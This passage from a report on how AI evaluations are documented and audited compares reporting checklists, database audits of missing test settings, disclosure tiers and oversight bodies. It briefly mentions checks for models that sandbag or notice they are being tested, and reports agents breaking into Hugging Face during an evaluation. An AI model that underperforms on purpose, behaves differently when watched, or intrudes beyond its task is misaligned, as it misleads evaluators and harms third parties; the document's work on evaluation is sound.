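- what they should publish about their methods and what they should hold back
- how they should test whole AI systems, and not just models
- how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be.

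Readers' ability to compare reports depends on how strictly evaluators must follow a template. A rigid template works well for a benchmark with 200 questions and one correct answer to each, but poorly for a human uplift study, where the report needs to explain how the investigators recruited people and assigned them to groups. If each evaluator can adapt the template, the reports may fit their tests but all contain different information.

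Medicine mostly settled on a short common checklist with extensions for particular study designs, after SORT's rigid format had failed in use. The AI documents take different approaches. STREAM has a fixed set of requirements for one subject. Evals-Consensus has one long list for everything and marks some entries "if relevant." *Evaluation Cards* lets evaluators leave fields blank. Nobody has yet tested which approach produces the most useful reports, so the network was probably right not to claim that it knew.

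In its proposal on disclosure, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada looks for principles that could apply to every kind of evaluator, so that readers can at least interpret and compare the results.

| Document | Who decided what went in | Who else had a say | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFORMS, 2024 | 19 researchers | – | Doing and reporting science that uses machine learning |
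| STREAM, August 2025 | Eight authors | 23 experts | Reporting chemical and biological tests |
| Evals-Consensus, June 2026 | 121 Delphi participants, rating a drafted list | The public, through a consultation | Doing and reporting AI evaluations of all kinds |
| Network guidance, July 2026 | Government institutes in a network of ten members | Industry and technical organizations at meetings | Doing automated evaluations |

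Evals-Consensus follows the medical procedure most closely, so it is the easiest to defend as a record of what a defined group of people thinks. This doesn't show that its advice is the most accurate, because a recommendation such as running a pilot can't be checked against a known answer.

### How quickly the documents age

The CONSORT group could wait five, nine and then fifteen years between versions because trial reports in both 1996 and 2025 needed to explain how researchers assigned patients to treatments.

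AI tests wear out much faster. Tidler and colleagues analyzed 60 language model benchmarks and found that half were saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the top to be distinguished. The main factors were age and a small number of questions. Keeping the questions private, which many evaluators rely on, did not reliably prevent saturation. In the same month, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a programming test it had released in August 2024, because many of its tasks were flawed and models had increasingly seen the material in training. The benchmark had lasted about 18 months, less time than the CONSORT group took between its writing meeting and publication.

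The new documents came out much faster than medical ones, but they still lag behind the field. Evals-Consensus came out a year after its main literature search. The reviewers left out the testing of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, because methods for testing them had only begun to develop. They still expect most of their recommendations to apply to agents. This seems right for advice such as registering a plan, but an agent's score can also depend on which tools it had, how long it could run and how much computing it could use. The network's July guidance concentrates on automated evaluations, and members were still discussing the difficulties of testing agents when they met in Seoul.

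Most of the time it takes to produce a consensus document goes to reviewing literature, holding meetings, writing explanations and waiting for journals, rather than asking people to rate items. Ng and colleagues kept their first Delphi round open for just over five weeks, although their checklist took more than three years in all. Saeri and colleagues completed three rounds in September, October and November 2025. An organization that already has a panel and a list could probably ask the panel to rate a few changed items every year.

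Some items, such as the exact model version, the number of runs and the scoring rule, would rarely need revision, because readers will want to know them for as long as people run tests. Other items depend on what models can currently do. The Evals-Consensus list includes checks for whether a model noticed that it was being tested, and for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Neither check would have made sense for the language models of 2019, and evaluators still lack a settled method for either. A panel can agree that evaluators should make such checks before anyone knows how to do them well, so these items will need revising soonest.

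### Versions of the guidance and versions of the test

Frequent revision makes reports harder to compare across years. If a checklist had 40 items one year and 50 the next, a developer that reported 32 items and then 35 would have disclosed more, but its adherence would have fallen from 80% to 70%. Anyone who tracks reports over time has to name the version they used, and a developer could choose whichever version made its report look best.

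The documents' developers have prepared for this to different degrees. TRIPOD-LLM's developers announced from the start that they would keep updating it. PREP-Eval has a version number in its title, so evaluators can at least say which version they followed. The government network calls its guidance its first, and NIST issued AI 800-2 as a draft. New versions of these documents could also keep most item numbers the same, as CONSORT did in 2010.

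Evaluators also have to track test versions. The AI documents are more demanding than CONSORT on this point, because a trial happens once, whereas people rerun a benchmark on every new model. The network advises evaluators to version and document their code. Under the Evals-Consensus list, whoever maintains a test should record changes, state when it is still valid for a new model, plan for its retirement, and name the events that should prompt a review, such as scores near the maximum or signs of contamination. Even if a benchmark's owners followed every sub-item, it could still become useless in 18 months, but users would know what to watch for.

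Even the names of tests and models can mislead. *Evaluation Cards* reports that the same model was listed as "gpt-4," "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places. It also cites a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known mathematics benchmark. The figure was in fact the accuracy on one section of MATH-500, a smaller test with a similar name. The paper's tool therefore attaches each score to a path from the benchmark family down to the particular section and scoring rule. The tool also has a field for marking a model or benchmark as maintained, deprecated or replaced, but it relies on developers to volunteer that information.

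## What AI evaluation reports contain, and who could demand more

*Evaluation Cards* presents a tool that gathers published test results into one database, which let its developers count how often basic information was missing. In early June 2026, the database held about 102,000 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

| What the researchers counted | Number examined | Result |
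|---|---|---|
| Entries without at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test | 50,461 entries | 96.5% |
| Completeness of each benchmark's 28-field record | 635 benchmarks | Median of 10.7% |
| Scores that only one party had reported | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark | 98.2% |

An entry is one model's result on one benchmark under one scoring rule. For most tests, the researchers looked for only two settings. Temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, was missing from 93.9% of entries. The maximum length of the model's output was missing from 95.6%. A model that reaches this limit partway through a calculation gets the question wrong, so a low limit can make it look worse at mathematics than it is. For tests of agents, the researchers also looked for an evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and none of those entries had either.

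Without such details, readers can't explain why testers disagree. Three organizations reported GPT-5 scores on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. In 94 of the 181 cases where the researchers could compare organizations on the same measure, the results differed by more than their 5% threshold. Some of these differences may come from mislabelling. On another benchmark, one organization reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two may not have tested the same model.

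### Omitted, or just not collected?

A blank in the database can mean that nobody published the detail or that the software missed it. This matters most for the 10.7% figure, which equals three fields out of 28. Much of a benchmark's record comes from a "card" that a language model compiles from papers and online repositories. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card, so the median benchmark almost certainly had none.

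In the results for GPT-5, the 64 benchmarks with cards were 93% complete and the others 11%. If the same pattern held across the database, adding cards for another 107 benchmarks would raise the median from about 11% to about 93%, even if nobody published anything new. Some benchmarks without cards may be poorly documented, but we can't tell how many from the median.

The missing settings are harder to dismiss, though the way the data was collected probably explains some of them. Part of the database comes from leaderboards, which may show a score but leave the settings in a paper that the software never processed. Some reasoning models also don't let users choose a temperature. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none.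 The researchers conclude that developers report less. The zero could also mean that the settings were lost when developers' scores were added to the database. Someone could find out by checking a random sample of the blank entries against the original reports.

The finding that most scores have only one reporter is the most secure. The database is incomplete, so it must miss some second reports, but even if ten times as many scores had several reporters, 82% would still have only one. That reporter is often someone other than the developer. Developers were the only reporters for 15.1% of pairs involving agent benchmarks and 0.8% of pairs involving safety benchmarks.

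### Three model reports compared with STREAM

Reading a few reports closely can avoid most of these collection problems. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published the reports before it existed.

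For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and then all three settled the disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Up to 23 criteria could apply to a test. For any one test, the Claude report fully or partly met at most 11 criteria, and the Gemini report at most five. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and eight of 22 for another.

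Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each company could have improved its report a good deal by copying the others. Gemini's report gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no intervals. No report met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

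Some of the missing details could change how readers interpret a result. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. The testers had asked for a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran its recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI wrote the report, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference.

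Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This result is much more worrying than a modest improvement on the previous Gemini.

The three companies were among the most open at the time, and some others had published no report for their main models. Reports may also have changed a lot since then. Reed and colleagues had the impression that they were becoming more detailed, but repeating the comparison with reports from 2026 would provide better evidence.

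### Academic papers

Academic papers usually go through some review but still leave out a great deal. *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. A language model extracted the information, and the researchers checked samples of its work against what people had extracted. The table covers only the papers they had in full text, about a quarter of the total.

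| Detail | Share of papers that gave it, where relevant |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| When they ran the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model could use tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Readers need to know which model the researchers tested and when, because companies can change the model behind a product's name. But an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the particular model. A doctor who reads that "AI" failed at a diagnosis may not realize that the researchers tested a cheap model with its reasoning turned off.

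The audit's title refers to the gap between the models that researchers test and the best ones available. The audit measures this gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points below the best public model at the time, a larger gap than the roughly eight points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

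The size of that gap depends heavily on a guess about when the models were tested. Most papers gave no test date, so the researchers assumed 180 days before publication. If they assumed a year, the gap fell to 3.83 points, and if they assumed no delay, it rose to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and a model with a score, the gap was 3.52 points. People who report test dates may also be more careful in other ways, so their gap may not be typical. The evidence that papers lag behind is strong under every assumption, but the claim that they are about a generation behind is much weaker. The researchers had also expected papers with negative conclusions to use older models than papers with positive ones, but they found no clear difference.

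The researchers' proposed checklist, VERSIO-AI, has 13 items. The three core items are the exact model version, the level of capability that the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. The researchers estimate that authors could report all three in about 500 characters. They want journals to require these details at submission and reviewers to check that the tested setup supports the conclusions. The trials of medical checklists suggest that this checking would matter more than the form. The researchers also suggest that funders make disclosure a condition of grants and pay for access to better models.

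*Frontier Lag* also cites an audit of 159 papers on medical uses of language models in leading journals. Of these, 96.9% named the model version, 50.9% gave the date and 49.1% gave the exact prompt. The share with a date is well above the 18.4% in the larger audit. Leading journals may have stricter editors, but they may also attract more careful authors.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. *Frontier Lag* cites the fall as a sign that reporting has not kept up with more complicated models.

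The fall is discouraging, but the 2025 edition changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean that the same companies answered the same questions less fully. For instance, if ten companies still averaged 58 and four new ones averaged 10, the overall average would drop to about 44. Many of the questions also concern training data, computing power and how people use the models, so a company could improve its evaluation reports without gaining many points.

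### What developers should not publish

Some details of a biological test, such as a prompt that reliably gets around the model's safeguards, would help an attacker as much as a tester. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore divides information by who should see it:

| Who should see it | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, models tested, general methods, main findings, limitations, and a sample question without its hazardous details |
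| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods, and how testers enhanced the model's abilities |
| Only those who need it to reduce the risk, such as the developer or a national security agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test questions |

These are defaults, and some depend on the result. If a test shows a model has a dangerous weakness, the evaluators might withhold the model's name until the developer has fixed the problem. If a model crosses a danger threshold, they may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts want more openness when a company claims its model *can't* do something dangerous, because the details of a failed attempt are less useful to an attacker and outsiders need them to check the claim.

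Publishing detailed reports on harmless models and short ones on dangerous models makes sense for security, but it would leave outsiders with the least evidence about the models that matter most. A sudden drop in detail could also alert attackers to a dangerous result.

The experts disagreed about how much to disclose publicly about enhancing a model. Many wanted testers to publish these techniques, but too few agreed to put them in the public tier. The forum's members have commercial as well as safety reasons to keep such techniques private, and readers can't easily tell which reason applies. Publishing a sample question was less controversial. The forum recommended it in March 2025, but in the following months three of its members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published the reports in which Reed and colleagues found no sample question.

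When a developer withholds details, STREAM relies on attestation, a public statement by a third party that has seen them. Reed and colleagues counted a criterion as met if the developer gave security as its reason for withholding details and published such a statement. For elicitation, the third party would confirm that the testers had followed good practice. A useful statement would specify what the third party saw and checked, because "We reviewed the methods" could mean a week spent with the test logs or half an hour on a call.

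*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that an evaluator may also need to keep its test questions secret from the developer to prevent contamination. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that runs tests in cryptographically secure environments. In principle, such a system could score a private model on private questions without either side handing its material to the other, but it would not show whether the questions were any good.

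### Who could play the editor's part?

Several people and institutions could press AI developers for missing details, but few have both the ability to read the report and the power to reject it, as an editor does.

| Possible enforcer | What it asks for | Who checks | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | A checklist with each paper | Volunteer reviewers | Rejection by that conference |
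| EU Code of Practice | A detailed report to the regulator | The European Commission's AI Office | Nothing for not signing, but large fines for breaking the law behind it |
| California's frontier AI law | A public report with each new frontier model | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | An internal safety team and an outside auditor | Auditors hired by each company | No legal penalty |
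| Public scores | Nothing compulsory | Researchers | A bad score |
| Buyers | Whatever the contract says | The buyer | The sale |

The NeurIPS conference rejects papers submitted without its checklist, which covers topics such as experimental settings and error bars. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they explain why, so the checklist enforces disclosure more than good practice. The checklist could improve academic papers, but a company releasing a commercial model doesn't need a conference to accept its report.

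**The EU Code of Practice.** The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most advanced models agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and evaluations, but the public may get only a summary. Meta declined to sign but still had to comply with the Act. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which is the closest any of these bodies comes to an editor's power to reject a paper.

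The AI Office can ask for details that would be dangerous to publish, but some of the Code's requirements are vague. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. A company could offer a week with the public version of a model and call that appropriate. A regulator can't easily enforce an undefined requirement, so a consensus document could help here.

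California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law does not require an independent audit or specify details that reports must include, such as the number of test runs, so a company could probably comply with a report that would score badly against STREAM.

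Its fines are also small for the largest companies. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue, while a 3% fine would be $600 million. A lawsuit by the attorney general would probably harm the company's reputation more than its finances.

Six companies signed the White House accord with President Trump in September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In December, they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews, and Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before there is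 an agreed standard to audit against. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding."

Companies have already begun to decide for themselves what compliance means. OpenAI presented its agreements with four outside assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this claim plausible and praised the choice of assessors. But he argued that the agreements fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The government could settle such questions by specifying what auditors must see and what they must publish.

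**Public scores.** Researchers can score a model report without anyone's permission, so this is the easiest option to start. The record so far is mixed, since the Transparency Index's average fell even though companies knew researchers would publish their scores. Scores can also mislead. *Evaluation Cards* warns that companies may present a complete record as proof of a good evaluation, and it awards no grades or pass marks for this reason. But without grades, companies that disclose little have less reason to be embarrassed.

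A large customer can refuse to buy a model until it sees the details of the model's evaluation. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US public law, including procurement law, already gives agencies the authority to demand more rigorous evaluation. An agency could, for example, require every bid to state the number of test runs and the exact model version. This would work best where several companies want the contract. However, buyers tend to care mainly about their own use. A tax office needs to know whether a model reads forms correctly, but has little reason to ask whether it could help someone make a virus. It may also keep the answers private.

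### The case for auditors

All of these bodies could demand fuller reports, but some critics think better reports are the wrong aim. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that published information can't be enough because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Investors rely on an auditor to inspect a company's bank records and publish an opinion. In the same way, AI auditors would interview a company's staff and examine non-public information, such as how the company trains its models and makes safety decisions.

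An auditor could catch problems that a checklist would miss. Suppose a company says it ran a test once and scored 72%. A reader can confirm that the report gives the number of runs, but an auditor with the computer logs might find nine other runs with lower scores. An auditor can also examine more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this, citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The problem arose well before release, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo's point about timing is sound, though it is one of OpenAI's four assessors and would benefit from more of this work.

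Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much they can learn from an audit. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors get more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors would also state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed. For example, a finding about a model's safeguards might expire when the company replaced them.

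The comparison with financial auditing is limited because AI evaluators have no rules for deciding whether a model is safe that are as settled as accountants' detailed rules for deciding whether a company has recorded a sale correctly. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted. Access doesn't remove that uncertainty, a point made by the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Outsiders would also have to take much of an auditor's opinion on trust, as they do with METR's redacted findings.

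Auditors also need someone to check them, particularly if the company chooses and pays them. Bak-Coleman has found gaps in one standard for evaluators' independence. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before people can move between auditing and industry jobs, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The US created such a body for financial auditors in 2002, after accounting scandals such as Enron's. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI, and that insurance could give companies another reason to accept audits. An insurer could penalize an unaudited company by refusing to cover it, while a voluntary checklist has no such penalty attached.

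The case for auditing is convincing for a company's secret methods and internal controls, because no published checklist can verify them. It is weaker for ordinary details such as the number of questions, the model version or the length limit, most of which a company could publish at almost no risk. An auditor would need a list of these details anyway to know what to look for. If the company published them, other researchers could check them and the auditor could spend the time on the logs. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter makes a similar request, asking evaluators inside companies to be open about their methods, their findings and the access they had.
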